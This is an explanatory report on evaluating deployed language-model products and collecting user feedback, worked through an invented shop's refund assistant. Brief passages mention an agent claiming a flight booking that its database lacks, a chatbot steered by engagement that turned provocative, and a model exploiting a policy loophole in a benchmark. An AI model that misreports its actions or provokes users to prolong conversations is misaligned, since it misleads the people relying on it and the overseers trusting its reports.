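# Building test sets and collecting user feedback for deployed language models

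## What is being tested, and with what

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. Companies use these models to build products such as assistants that answer customers, software that writes up medical consultations, and tools that edit code. The people who run such a product need to know whether it does its job and whether the next version will do it better. Finding out is called evaluation, or "evals" for short. It relies partly on what real users say and do, and partly on prepared inputs for which someone has written down what a good response looks like.

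### A product is more than its model

A team building this kind of product typically rents the model from a provider and adds the rest itself. It writes standing instructions for the model (the system prompt) and sets up a search over its own documents that passes relevant passages to the model along with the user's question (retrieval). It also supplies tools, which are functions the model can call to look something up or change something, and designs the user interface. When the model chooses its own next steps and tools, the system is usually called an agent.

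One user message can set off several calls to the model. *From Prompt Engineering to Programmatic Prompting* (2026) describes a customer-support agent with separate prompts for routing a request, answering from retrieved documents, picking a tool, reviewing the answer for safety and summarising, with branches and retries between them. Whether the customer gets what she came for, how long she waits and how much the conversation costs all depend on the whole system, so examining a single prompt can't determine them. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* similarly points out that testing an agent means testing the model together with its harness, the code that feeds the model its inputs and carries out its tool calls.

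A model's score is different from a product's score. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target*, take two models that score 62 and 58 on the same test. If both ran inside the same harness, the gap supports a claim about the models, at least in that harness. If each ran inside an agent that its makers had tuned for it, the scores compare complete systems, and nobody can credit the gap to the model alone. They compare this to the difference between testing an engine on a bench and timing a Formula 1 lap, which also depends on the car, the driver, the tyres and the strategy. The harness also affects how much of a conversation the model can see. When the conversation grows too long, the harness has to drop or shorten something, and the model may then fail on a question it would have answered with the earlier messages still in view.

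The two activities are usually called *model-level evaluation*, which relies mainly on benchmarks (public, standard tests used to compare models across organisations), and *product-level evaluation*, which covers the complete system and the setting in which people use it. OpenAI's *How evals drive the next chapter in AI for businesses* (2025) makes a similar distinction between "frontier evals" of its models and "contextual evals" of a particular product or workflow.

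### One refund conversation

The example here is an invented online shop whose support assistant handles 10,000 conversations a week and sends an average of five replies in each, or about 50,000 in total. The assistant consists of a rented model, a system prompt, a search over the shop's help pages, and tools that look up an order, issue a refund or pass the conversation to a member of staff. The shop takes back unwanted goods for 30 days after delivery and refunds faulty ones for 90.

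A customer writes that her new kettle leaks and that she wants to return it. The assistant asks for the order number. The order tool shows that the kettle was delivered 41 days ago and that she paid €40 and has not been refunded. A search of the help pages finds the page on returning unwanted goods. The assistant replies that the return period ended 11 days ago. She explains again, in different words, that the kettle is broken. The assistant apologises and repeats the 30-day rule, and she clicks the thumbs-down button and leaves.

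The full record of all this is a *trace*: the messages, the search and the page it found, and the tool call and its result. hamel.dev's *Q: What is a trace?* (2025) points out that vendors of logging software differ on where a trace begins and ends; here a trace always covers one whole conversation or task. The thumbs-down is *explicit feedback*, which includes the ratings, comments and reports that users give on purpose. Her second attempt to explain is *implicit feedback*, a sign of satisfaction or trouble in what a user does or writes next.

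Someone at the shop can turn the trace into a *test case*, which pairs one input with a statement of what a good response must and must not do. The input is the conversation up to when the customer gives the order number, along with a copy of the order record and the date. The assistant must refund €40 and tell her so. It must not apply the 30-day limit or promise a refund that it has not made. Researchers build test tasks for support agents from similar parts. Each task in τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, has a customer with a history and a goal, a database in a known state and a set of policy rules, according to *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026).

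Whatever decides if a response passes is a *grader*. It can be a piece of code, a person or a language model, and a language model in this role is an *LLM judge*. One test case can have several graders, because what the assistant writes and what it has done are separate matters. Anthropic's example is an agent that announces a booked flight when the airline's database holds no reservation. τ-bench covers both sides: as *Lost in Simulation* (2026) explains, a task counts as a success only if the database ends in the one correct state and the agent's messages contain the required information. The shop does something similar, and the original conversation comes out like this:

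| Requirement | Grader | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The order record shows a refund of €40 | Code | Fail |
| The reply tells the customer about the refund | LLM judge | Fail |
| The reply does not apply the 30-day limit | LLM judge | Fail |
| The reply promises no refund that the record lacks | Code and LLM judge | Pass |

The test case fails because the shop requires a pass on every line. A team can instead weight the lines and set a minimum total. The failure belongs to the assistant as a whole. The trace shows that it began with the search, which found the page on unwanted goods but missed the one on faulty goods. The same model might well have issued the refund if it had received the right page, and a model with a better benchmark score would still have received the wrong page.

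A *golden set* is a curated, versioned collection of test cases whose expected behaviours people have checked. Within it, teams often keep two separate suites. The *regression suite* contains cases the product already passes, and the team runs it to catch anything that breaks, so a score much below 100% is a warning. To measure improvement, the team uses a *capability suite* of cases the product often fails, which should start with a low score. As the product improves, that score rises until the suite no longer shows any improvement, which is called *saturation*.

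### Quality, measurement, number, threshold

Suppose the shop's managers ask whether the assistant is good at refunds, and an engineer answers "92%". That answer combines several things. *Results-Actionability Gap* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026), an interview study of people who build such products, separates them with four terms. A *construct* is the quality the team cares about. A *measurement* is a procedure that makes this quality observable, such as a grading scheme, a customer survey or an expert's reading. A *metric* is a measurement that produces a number, so an expert's written opinion is a measurement but not a metric. A *criterion* is the level that counts as good enough. In the paper's example, accuracy is the construct, and one way to measure it is the F1 score, a number from 0 to 1 that falls when a system raises false alarms or misses real cases. The criterion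 is "F1 above 0.95".

| Term | At the shop |
|---|---|
| Construct | Refund requests end as the shop's policy says they should |
| Measurement | Graders check the assistant's work on 200 refund test cases |
| Metric | Share of cases passed: 184 of 200, or 92% |
| Criterion | At least 95%, or 190 cases |

The assistant is six cases short, and people may object to that result for different reasons. The head of support may feel that a correct refund is still poor service if it takes the customer nine messages, which is a disagreement about the construct. An engineer who has caught the LLM judge failing good replies is objecting to the measurement. A manager who would settle for 90% is disputing the criterion. That dispute is about how many wrongly handled refunds the shop is willing to accept, and better graders can't settle it. *Position: Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science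 Measurement Challenge* (2025) borrows a similar separation from the social sciences. One benefit it describes is that people without technical training can join the argument about what the concept should mean.

Measuring a construct always involves a choice. Helpfulness could mean that customers complete their task, that they give high ratings, or that trained readers mark the replies as good, and each of these measures captures something the others miss. In *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, Commey (2026) defines "helpful" for a support chatbot as replying within five seconds, giving next steps that the customer can act on, and avoiding jargon. A computer can time the reply, but checking for jargon requires a reader of some kind. "Accurate" means that the retrieved documents support every factual claim, that dates and numbers match those documents, and that the chatbot declines to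 answer when the documents are not enough.

The vocabulary is not settled. Chrome for Developers' *Your mental model for AI testing*, a Google course for web developers, uses "criteria" for the qualities under test. This report calls those qualities constructs and uses "criterion" only for a threshold.

### Why the same request can get different replies

An ordinary software test feeds a program an input and compares the output with the one correct answer. This works for code that adds sales tax to a price, but much less well for the assistant, partly because it may respond differently to the same message.

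Much of this variation comes from the way models write. A model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a raw score z for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is a setting called temperature. The software then usually draws the next token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives a toy example in which a support agent has just read "refund order please" and can continue in four ways. The scores are 2.5 for looking up the order, 1.35 for escalating the case, 1.0 for asking a question and −1.0 for denying the request. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities are about 64%, 20%, 14% and 2%. With those probabilities, a shop's assistant would deny about 190 of 10,000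 identical requests. A lower temperature favours the top choice, and a higher one spreads the probabilities more evenly. At 0.5, the lookup rises to 87% and the denial falls to 0.1%.

In a chatbot that only talks, a different token may change only the phrasing of a reply. In an agent, it can start a different tool call, and the result affects everything that follows. Hydari and Iqbal therefore distinguish variation in wording from variation in action. Two polite versions of "your refund is on its way" are equivalent for the customer, but it matters to them whether the agent issues a refund or escalates the case.

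Setting the temperature to zero makes the software choose the most probable token every time, but the product can still give different answers to the same question. The provider's servers process several customers' requests together, and the size of the batch can slightly change the rounding in the arithmetic. When two tokens are nearly tied, this can change which one is chosen. Answers can also change because the shop edits its help pages, an order passes its 90th day, a tool times out, or the provider updates the model.

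The other difficulty is that many replies can be right. A character-by-character comparison would treat Commey's two example sentences, "The capital of France is Paris" and "Paris serves as France's capital", as different answers. A reply about the kettle refund can put the apology first or last, and can take one sentence or four. Replies with opposite meanings can also look almost the same, as "we can refund this" and "we can't refund this" do. Nobody writes down everything that makes a reply good, and a short answer that suits one customer may leave out information another needs. Even a carefully written test can leave out a good solution. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task in τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected answer. So test cases for these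 products mostly state what a response must and must not do, and teams often run the same case more than once.

### From feedback to release

The work runs in a cycle. The shop's staff use feedback from the week's conversations to find traces that may be worth reading. In *error analysis*, they read a sample, note what went wrong and count each kind of failure. The failures that matter become test cases in the golden set. Somebody then changes the system prompt, the search, a tool or the model, and runs the old and new versions on the same cases. This is *offline evaluation*, testing on stored inputs with no live users. Graders mark the responses, and the team compares the results. If the new version looks better, the shop may run an *A/B test* before releasing it to everyone, giving it to a randomly chosen share of customers while the rest keep the old one, and comparing what happens. The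 release brings new conversations and feedback, and the cycle begins again. Commey calls the phases define, test, diagnose and fix, and OpenAI calls them specify, measure and improve. In the case of the kettle, a developer might change the search so that "leaks" brings up the page on faulty goods, run the golden set to see whether the refund now goes through and whether anything else has broken, and then move the test case into the regression suite.

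## Collecting feedback from users

Products collect explicit feedback, like the kettle customer's thumbs-down, and implicit feedback, like her second attempt to explain, through several channels. Some channels require more effort from users than others, and low-effort feedback usually reveals little about the reasons behind it.

### Ratings, comments and complaints

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each reply let users rate it with one click as they read it, but the rating doesn't include a reason. The kettle customer may have disliked having to explain herself twice, or she may have objected to the shop's returns policy, which changing the assistant would not fix. A star rating takes slightly more thought and can separate a mediocre reply from a useless one, but two customers with the same opinion may give different numbers of stars. Neither format works for some qualities. When Google's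 NotebookLM team wanted to know whether its AI-generated podcasts were entertaining, neither yes-or-no ratings nor numbered scales were adequate, according to van der Maden and colleagues.

Many products follow a thumbs-down with a menu of reasons. The form for Gemini in Google's Workspace office software offers options such as "offensive / unsafe" and "not factually correct", according to Google's privacy page, updated in October 2026. The menu requires a second click and produces answers that a team can count, but it covers only the reasons its designers thought of. "Not factually correct" would fit the kettle reply badly, because the shop does have a 30-day rule and the assistant applied it to the wrong kind of return. Researchers have tried much more detailed menus. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), people mark a passage they like and choose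 among twenty reasons, such as that it answers the question directly or flags an important caveat. This shows which sentence they liked, but paid annotators will accept the extra work more readily than a customer who wants a refund.

A free-text box lets users give a reason nobody anticipated, or even the right answer ("it's faulty, so I have 90 days"). But writing takes effort, so many people leave the box empty, and someone has to read and sort the comments before they can be counted.

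A survey at the end of a conversation can ask about all of it, including whether the customer's problem went away. But it interrupts customers after they have finished, and it doesn't show which reply went wrong. *Designing Customer Feedback for Subscription Boxes* (Hu, Ahn and Jasin, 2026) cites average response rates of about 29% for online surveys and 13% for surveys inside apps.

Some products show two replies side by side and ask which is better. People find this easier than rating a single reply on a scale, but they have to read twice as much, and the winner may still be a bad reply. The method works less well for assistants that take actions than for those that only talk, since a shop's assistant, for example, can't both issue a refund and refuse it. The best-known side-by-side comparisons come from Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors judge anonymous models. *User Feedback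 in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compares conversations from the site, released as the LMSYS dataset, with those in WildChat, whose users got free access to a model in exchange for their logs. The arena conversations, which came from people testing models rather than people who needed something from them, were shorter and contained more edge cases and ill-defined tasks.

Support tickets take users the most effort to write and often describe the consequence of a problem, such as a refund that never arrived. They may come days later with no link to the conversation. Some customers give up without writing one, so the number of tickets doesn't reliably show how common a problem is.

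### What users do and write next

Logs can record users' behaviour in every conversation without any extra effort from them, but most actions are ambiguous. Someone who edits a drafted email may have found it nearly right or badly wrong. A request for a new reply can mean that the first one failed, or that the user wants a second to choose from. Copying suggests that the text was useful, though people also copy bad answers to show to colleagues. A customer who leaves after one reply may have found her answer or given up.

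A later record can sometimes show whether the customer who left had given up. If she wrote to the support team the next day, she had. *MARS* (2026), which describes a system that picks a model for each request, lists task completion and workflow checks, along with ratings and accepted edits, as feedback a deployed assistant could use. For the shop, the obvious check is whether the refund went through.

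Time spent talking is a particularly misleading signal. *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023) reports that a chatbot steered towards replies that tended to prolong conversations produced more controversial or unfriendly messages. Steering it towards messages that were likely to get any reply at all produced the most controversial ones, possibly because provoking users draws one more answer.

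Users' follow-up messages are easier to interpret. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, sorted the feedback in such messages into five types. One of the researchers read 300 conversations from LMSYS and set aside those that were offensive or not in English. Of the remaining 223 conversations, 77 contained feedback, with 101 cases in total.

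| Type | What a shop customer might write | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats or rephrases the request | "The kettle is broken, I want to return it" | 37 |
| Points out the error and gives the fix | "No, faulty goods have 90 days" | 18 |
| Points out the error only | "That's wrong" | 13 |
| Asks for clarification | "Does that include the delivery charge?" | 24 |
| Praises the reply | "Great, thank you" | 9 |

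Users rarely praise replies, since praise gets them nothing, while a correction may get them a better answer. A request for clarification is a milder complaint that the reply was broadly what the user wanted but lacked something they expected.

These categories can be applied very broadly. Liu and colleagues used the same five types and labelled every user message after the first in each conversation. In 34 randomly chosen WildChat conversations, they found feedback in 30 of the 34 second messages and in 85 of the 86 messages from the fifth onwards. They count "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" as negative feedback, since the first plot did not fully satisfy the user. That is defensible, but a team that counts this way can't treat the total as a count of failures, because many of the messages counted are ordinary steps in a long task.

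Sorting thousands of messages by hand is impractical, so researchers have used language models instead, though early results were modest. The 2024 study's model flagged 134 passages, of which 58 were correct, and missed 43 of the 101 cases. Liu and colleagues tried GPT-4o-mini with a better prompt on their fully labelled conversations. It found 36% of the feedback, and 61% of what it flagged was correct. Both models are more than two years old and newer ones should do better, but a team still needs a few hundred hand-labelled messages to know how well its classifier works.

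The content of a complaint can be more useful than the fact that someone complained. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) had models revise replies with and without the user's objection. They first planted errors in good replies, so that they knew what needed fixing. The larger of two models fixed 96% with the feedback and 86% without it, while the smaller fixed 78% and 43%. On 1,000 real cases, the larger model fixed 89% with the feedback and 70% without it, and the smaller fixed 53% and 26%. The real-world figures are less certain because an LLM judge decided what counted as fixed, and its verdicts on those cases agreed only weakly with a human's.

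Their study also shows that much feedback is personal. A model that screened the real messages classified only 48% of them as relevant to everyone who might ask the same question. For example, one user asked for a pasta recipe and then said it should be vegan, which doesn't mean the first recipe was wrong. At the shop, "faulty goods have 90 days" should change the assistant's answers to all customers, while "please keep it shorter" may apply only to the person who wrote it.

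### How the two kinds compare at Google

In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) measured both ratings and follow-up messages in Cider Chat, an assistant inside the programming environment that Google's own developers use. More than 10,000 people used Cider Chat between 10 March and 11 May 2025. The researchers randomly sampled 372 of those who had made more than ten requests. These developers sent about 36,000 messages across about 6,300 conversations.

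Each reply had thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Developers used them on about 200 turns (0.6%), in about 120 conversations. Nam and colleagues attribute this to developers lacking the motivation to interrupt their work.

For the other measure, a language model (Gemini 1.5 Flash) rated each message that followed a reply on a five-point scale from extremely negative to extremely positive. Pasted error messages caused false alarms at first because they look like complaints, so the researchers added a step to separate out the developer's own words and score only those. About 83% of turns could be scored. The rest were opening messages, which had no reply to react to. Of all turns, 7% were negative, 1% positive and 75% neutral. The method therefore detected positive or negative sentiment in about 8% of turns, more than 13 times as many as the thumbs ratings covered.

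To check the labels, two of the researchers read 50 messages from each category in context. They agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.72 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The automatic label matched their final label in 75% of cases: 85% for negative messages, 75% for neutral and 69% for positive. The sample had equal numbers from each category, but about nine in ten scored messages in real traffic are neutral, so the overall 75% does not directly give the accuracy in real traffic. The labels also tended to agree with users' thumbs ratings, but only 32 turns had both a rating and a non-neutral label.

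Such messages may be harder to judge in other settings. Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT*, a commentary on research into general use of the chatbot, reports a kappa of 0.13, barely better than chance agreement, for people who judged users' satisfaction. A developer whose code won't compile probably shows annoyance more clearly than someone chatting about a holiday.

Nam and colleagues then checked whether unhappy developers stopped using the tool. They averaged each person's sentiment over four weeks and looked at whether that person made any request in the next four. The correlation was 0.15, which is statistically significant but weak, and sentiment accounts for about 2% of the variation in who came back. The sample also left out people who made ten requests or fewer, who may include the most disappointed users. Return data also arrives late and can't be used to tell what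 went wrong. The share of suggestions that users accept, a common measure for autocomplete, works less well for chat, where there is often nothing to accept.

The researchers recommend using sentiment mainly to filter for conversations worth reading. Negative conversations lasted about ten turns, compared with six for positive and four for neutral ones, so length could serve as a second filter. Neither filter shows whether an answer was correct, because a developer can be angry at a correct answer or pleased with a subtly wrong one.

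### What 300 ratings a week can show

If the shop's customers click as rarely as Google's developers, 50,000 replies a week will produce about 300 ratings. If 30% of those ratings are thumbs-down, the staff will have about 90 rejected replies to read each week, which is plenty for a small team to learn from.

For comparing versions, 300 is very few. Say the shop wants to notice if a new version raises the thumbs-down share from 30% to 35%. It accepts a 5% risk of seeing a difference where none exists (the significance level) and wants an 80% chance of catching a real one (the power). The standard formula gives the number of ratings it needs for each version:

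n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.35 × 0.65) / (0.35 − 0.30)² ≈ 1,370

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. At 300 ratings a week, collecting the roughly 1,400 ratings needed for the new version takes nearly five weeks, assuming it answers every customer and the old version already has as many ratings. If the two run at the same time on half the customers each, the comparison takes more than nine weeks. Detecting a rise from 30% to 32% would need about 8,400 ratings per version, or 28 weeks of full traffic. The formula also treats every rating as independent, but Google's 200 ratings came from only 120 conversations, so the real requirement is probably higher. The few customers who leave ratings may also differ from the rest.

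Follow-up messages would supply far more material. At Google's rates, the shop would receive about 4,000 messages a week that express some sentiment, about 3,500 of them negative. Some of those labels would be wrong, and shoppers may express themselves differently from programmers, but an hour of traffic could still give the staff enough messages to read for a day.

### Thumbs or stars

The shop might hope to get more out of each rating by replacing the thumbs with five stars. The gain depends on how many customers the longer scale puts off. Hu and colleagues worked out this trade-off for companies that ask customers which products to put in a subscription box. They compare formats by the expected information per customer asked:

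information per customer asked = Q × α × β

Q is the number of questions, α is the share of customers who complete them, and β is the information in one answer relative to that in a like/dislike answer. Information here means how precisely one answer lets us estimate the average customer's opinion, on a scale where observing a customer's exact degree of liking would score 1.

They estimated β from film ratings on the site MovieLens, for a company that wants to pick the ten best of 200 films. Near the boundary between tenth and eleventh place, a five-point answer carried 0.78 and a like/dislike answer 0.45, so β, the ratio of the two, is about 1.7. A five-point scale is therefore better if it reduces completion by less than about 40%. In a test that Netflix reported in 2017, thumbs drew about three times as many ratings as stars, a large enough difference to make thumbs clearly better. At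 that rate, the shop would collect 100 star ratings instead of 300 thumbs, and they would be worth about 173 thumbs. If only a quarter of the raters dropped out, the remaining 225 star ratings would be worth about 390 thumbs.

The figure of 1.7 does not hold for every five-point scale. Most people liked the films near the boundary, so a like said little about any of them. The shop's thumbs split 70 to 30, and by the same formula each answer then carries about 0.58. If a star rating still carried 0.78, stars would do better than thumbs on this measure only if the shop lost less than about a quarter of its raters. The method also doesn't count how ratings help the shop find conversations worth reading, which may be the larger part of their value.

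Survey length has a similar limit, because more people abandon longer surveys. With completion rates that Hu and colleagues assumed for illustration, a survey with seven five-point questions yields no more information than one with five (1.57 against 1.59). They know of no public experiment that varied both survey length and rating scale, and they advise companies to assign customers to formats at random and compare completion rates. The shop could do that in a week or two by showing thumbs to half its customers and stars to the rest.

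### What to store with a rating

A thumbs-down recorded without its context can only be counted. Van der Maden and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners and found teams that had plenty of evaluation data but couldn't use it to make improvements, because they couldn't tell whether a failure came from the prompt, the retrieval or the model. A team can work this out later only if the product recorded all three at the time.

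| Stored with the rating | In the kettle conversation | What the team can find out |
|---|---|---|
| The exact reply and the messages before it | The second refusal and everything that led to it | Which answer she rejected |
| Model version and settings | The provider's full version name, the temperature | Whether complaints began with a model update |
| Versions of the system prompt, search and tools | Those live on that day | Whether the shop's own change caused them |
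| Retrieved text | The page on unwanted goods | Whether the model had the right page |
| Tool calls and results | Delivered 41 days ago, €40 paid, no refund | Whether the model had the right facts |
| Any reason, comment or later message | None | What she objected to |

The shop should keep the retrieved text itself or a dated copy, because a link will soon lead to an edited page. It should also log which customers saw the buttons so it can work out what share of them responded.

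An episode at Anthropic shows why it matters to record which version of a system produced each reply. In August and September 2025, three infrastructure bugs degraded the replies of its Claude models. The first bug initially affected 0.8% of requests to one model, but a routine change in how the company distributed traffic among its servers raised the share to 16% in the worst hour. Users who had reached a faulty server were likely to reach it again, so some people had constant trouble while others noticed nothing. In *A postmortem of three recent issues*, Anthropic writes that it saw complaints increase but had no clear way to connect them to its recent changes. A record of which server and configuration had produced each rejected reply would have narrowed the search.

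In spring 2026, users complained for six weeks about Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) attributes the complaints to three separate product changes, each of which reached different users on its own schedule. The model's weights had not changed, so knowing only the model's name would not have explained the complaints. Many such complaints also appear in public posts, which have no attached record that an engineer could use to look up the user's version or settings. For example, Fortune (2026) quotes a user who had found the tool "barely usable for me in the past couple of days".

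### Consent, redaction, retention and access

A more complete record reveals more about the customer. The kettle trace includes an order number and a purchase, and other customers will type in addresses or mention an illness. Companies differ on what they think a customer permits them to keep by clicking thumbs up or thumbs down.

In Gemini for Workspace, a rating includes the prompt, source documents and reply only if the user leaves the sharing boxes ticked. Google may keep feedback for up to 18 months and does not use it to train the models behind these services. When a user of Anthropic's business products gives a thumbs rating, the company stores the entire conversation and the model settings for up to five years, according to *Is my data used for model training?* Anthropic separates this data from user and customer IDs and may train models on it. It leaves out raw content from connected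 services such as Google Drive, which protects the customer's files but may also remove the document that caused a bad reply. The owner of a business account can switch ratings off.

If a ChatGPT user who has opted out of training rates a response, OpenAI may still train on the whole conversation, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*. OpenAI does not train on business data by default. In its Playground, a page where developers try out models, a thumbs-down offers the choice of sharing the conversation up to that point, including uploaded files. The shop should state its own rule next to the button, so customers can read it before they click.

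In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a legal basis for using such records. Two possible bases are consent and legitimate interest. *Relying on the legal basis of legitimate interests* (2026), from the French data protection authority, CNIL, sets out the conditions for the second. The interest must be lawful and specific, the personal data must be necessary for it, and the effect on people must not be disproportionate. Improving a product can qualify, but much depends on what customers would reasonably expect. CNIL says a coaching platform needs consent to train a chatbot on private exchanges between clients and their coaches. A retailer that reuses self-checkout recordings to improve the system's error detection can generally rely on legitimate interest, provided that it limits re-identification, informs customers and lets them object easily. The guidance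 is about developing AI systems, but the shop's assistant seems much more like the self-checkout example than the coaching one. CNIL's *AI and GDPR* adds that if the shop later trains a model on the conversations and the model might memorise personal data, the shop must inform the people concerned.

*AI Privacy Risks & Mitigations Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025), a report by the outside expert Isabel Barbera for the European Data Protection Board, gives more practical advice. It warns against purposes as broad as "developing and improving an AI system" and recommends replacing identifying details immediately after collection and automating deletion. It also notes that the model's provider may log inputs and outputs for its own debugging. Deleting traces after six months achieves little if a shop's provider keeps copies for longer, so the shop's contract with the provider should also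 set how long the provider can keep them.

To keep the trace useful after redaction, the shop can replace the customer's name and order number with invented ones and shift all the dates by the same number of days. It must keep the 41 days since delivery, the €40 and the leak, because the right answer depends on them.

Finally, someone has to read the conversations, which users often don't expect. Human reviewers see some chats in the consumer version of Gemini, and Google keeps those chats for up to three years even if the user deletes her history, according to a help page dated March 2025. Terms.Law, a site that checks such terms automatically, found the same period in force in June 2026. Anthropic restricts when its engineers may look at conversations, especially those that no user has reported as feedback, and it acknowledges that this slowed the search for the bugs of 2025. The shop could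 also restrict access by having a few trained staff read redacted traces, starting with those that customers had rated, and requiring anyone who needed the original to record why.

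## What user feedback shows and where it misleads

Feedback can mislead in several ways. The customers who respond may differ from those who don't. A customer may like an answer that is wrong or dislike one that is right, and a complaint may reflect one person's taste rather than a fault that affects everyone in the same situation. Each problem needs its own check, because collecting more ratings won't reveal that customers like a wrong answer, and an expert who reads rated replies learns nothing about customers who gave no feedback.

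### The customers who don't respond

Hong and Potteiger (2026), in *Dimensionality in Satisfaction Ratings*, tried to measure how customers who leave no rating differ from those who do. A consumer-goods company had handled 8,880 support conversations in 30 days, some through a chat assistant and some by phone. Customers rated 537 of them, or 6%. Hong and Potteiger used GPT-4.1 to estimate the customer's satisfaction from every transcript, on a scale of 1 to 5. The estimates averaged 3.62 for the conversations with a rating and 2.91 for the 8,343 without one.

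The paper gives 2.91 as the figure for all customers, but it is the average for the silent ones only. The average for everyone is slightly higher:

(537 × 3.62 + 8,343 × 2.91) / 8,880 ≈ 2.95

The survey therefore overstates satisfaction by about 0.67 points. Statisticians call this nonresponse bias, and it follows a simple rule:

bias = (1 − response rate) × (average of those who respond − average of those who don't)

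Here that is 0.94 × 0.71, or about 0.67. At the shop, where customers rate about 0.6% of replies, the first factor is almost exactly 1. The result then depends almost entirely on how much customers who don't rate replies differ from those who do, which the ratings can't measure.

The reliability of the 0.67 depends on the accuracy of the model's estimates. Hong and Potteiger prompted GPT-4.1 to give more weight to how the customer felt at the end of the chat. It could return no score if the transcript offered too little to go on, so the overall average assumes that it scored a similar share of both groups. On 385 chats that had both an estimate and the customer's own rating, the two correlated at 0.65, and the estimates were neither too high nor too low on average, though in 83 chats they differed by two points or more. Without those 83, the correlation rises to 0.91, but dropping the worst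 disagreements would improve almost any correlation, and Hong and Potteiger don't present it as a validation. They ran the prompt only once on each transcript, so nobody knows how much the scores would vary between runs.

A more serious limit is that every check used customers who had responded. For the gap to disappear, the model would have to score customers who didn't respond 0.71 points too low on average. It may well score them somewhat too low. In 29 of the 44 chats that it badly underestimated, the customer gave a good rating even though the problem remained unsolved, often because the assistant had taken down the details and passed the case on. If many nonrespondents had similar chats, the model will have scored them too low. If it scored nonrespondents 0.3 points too low on average, the survey would overstate satisfaction by about 0.39 points instead of 0.67.

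Most of the ratings also came from the chat, while the unrated conversations include phone calls, so part of the difference may be due to the channel. The model's scores for how well the agent handled the conversation show a similar gap (4.00 against 3.42), but they add little support because the same model produced them from the same transcripts. Customers who left no rating were probably less satisfied, but it's unclear from the study by how much. The researchers work at Dimension Labs, whose platform produced the scores, so an independent replication would be useful.

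### Why some channels lean negative

Many practitioners expect the opposite result. Rudd, Andrews and Tully (2025), in *A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems*, warn that user feedback "tends to be biased toward negative experiences". Both views can be right, because different people use each channel and each collects a different kind of feedback.

The consumer-goods company asked for a rating at the end of each chat, so customers who gave up halfway may never have seen the question. People usually file support tickets because something went wrong. Follow-up messages also lean negative, since users rarely bother with praise. Anthropic suspects that its thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings over-represent very good and very bad replies, since people react to replies that stand out.

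Written comments lean negative, even from satisfied users. Loop, Bertram and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Multi-Label Classification and Generative AI for Scalable Analysis of User Feedback*, compared comments with satisfaction scores from the same people at the software company SAP. In a survey inside SAP's applications, 67% of comments were negative, but only 43% of commenters said they were dissatisfied. Of those who wrote a negative comment, 22% were satisfied or very satisfied.

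The contrast was sharper in a survey about SAP's tutorials, where about 60% of the comments were negative, yet 63% of the people who commented gave the tutorial 9 or 10 out of 10 when asked how likely they were to recommend it. The comment box had asked how SAP could improve the tutorial, which invites criticism even from satisfied readers. Negative comments also averaged 153 characters, against 35 for positive ones. Positive comments made up about a third of the total but only 9% of the text, so someone who skims the comments will think opinion is worse than it is. Language models can also give too much weight to negative statements, as SAP's first automatic summaries did.

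Only a minority of users give ratings, and few of those write a comment. In SAP's two surveys, 7% and 12% of respondents wrote one. At those rates, the shop's 300 weekly ratings would include 21 to 36 comments. The shop should therefore report both ratings per reply and comments per rating. Researchers often leave out such figures. *From Sentiment Classification to Actionable and Responsible Feedback* (2026) reviews 421 studies that used software to analyse students' evaluations of teaching. Only 27 gave enough information to work out what share of students had written comments, and 22 discussed nonresponse bias.

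### Correcting for who responds

The shop can start by using its records to compare customers who left ratings with those who didn't. The records show who received a refund and who contacted support again within a week. If 10% of rated conversations led to a second contact and 20% of unrated ones did, the customers who left ratings tended to have better outcomes.

It can then weight the ratings so that they match the whole traffic. Suppose refunds make up 35% of the assistant's replies but only 15% of the ratings, because customers with delivery questions click more often:

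| Topic | Share of replies | Ratings | Thumbs-up | Weight per rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | 40% | 180 | 80% | 0.67 |
| Refunds | 35% | 45 | 40% | 2.33 |
| Other | 25% | 75 | 64% | 1.00 |

Of the 300 ratings, 210 are thumbs-up, or 70%. Each weight is the topic's share of replies divided by its share of ratings, and with these weights the figure falls to 62%:

0.40 × 80% + 0.35 × 40% + 0.25 × 64% = 62%

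SAP uses a version of this method called raking, which can handle several characteristics at once. The shop would adjust the weights until the topics match, then adjust them until new and returning customers match, and repeat both steps until the weights fit both. The shop needs only the totals for each characteristic, not for every combination.

Weighting makes the result less precise, because a few ratings now count for a lot. A standard approximation of the effective sample size divides the square of the summed weights by the sum of the squared weights. Here that gives 300² / 400 = 225, so the weighted ratings are about as informative as 225 unweighted ones.

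The method also assumes that within each topic, the customers who rate resemble those who don't. If customers who are refused a refund tend to leave without rating, the 40% is too high and weighting won't correct it. You also can't tell how far the groups' opinions differ from a visible difference between them. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a survey of people who use AI chat assistants, compares respondents who finished the questionnaire with those who stopped partway. 81% of finishers used an assistant daily, against 29% of those who stopped. Average satisfaction with ChatGPT was 3.83 among finishers and 3.50 among those who stopped, but only 20 of those who stopped had rated it, too few to tell whether the difference was real.

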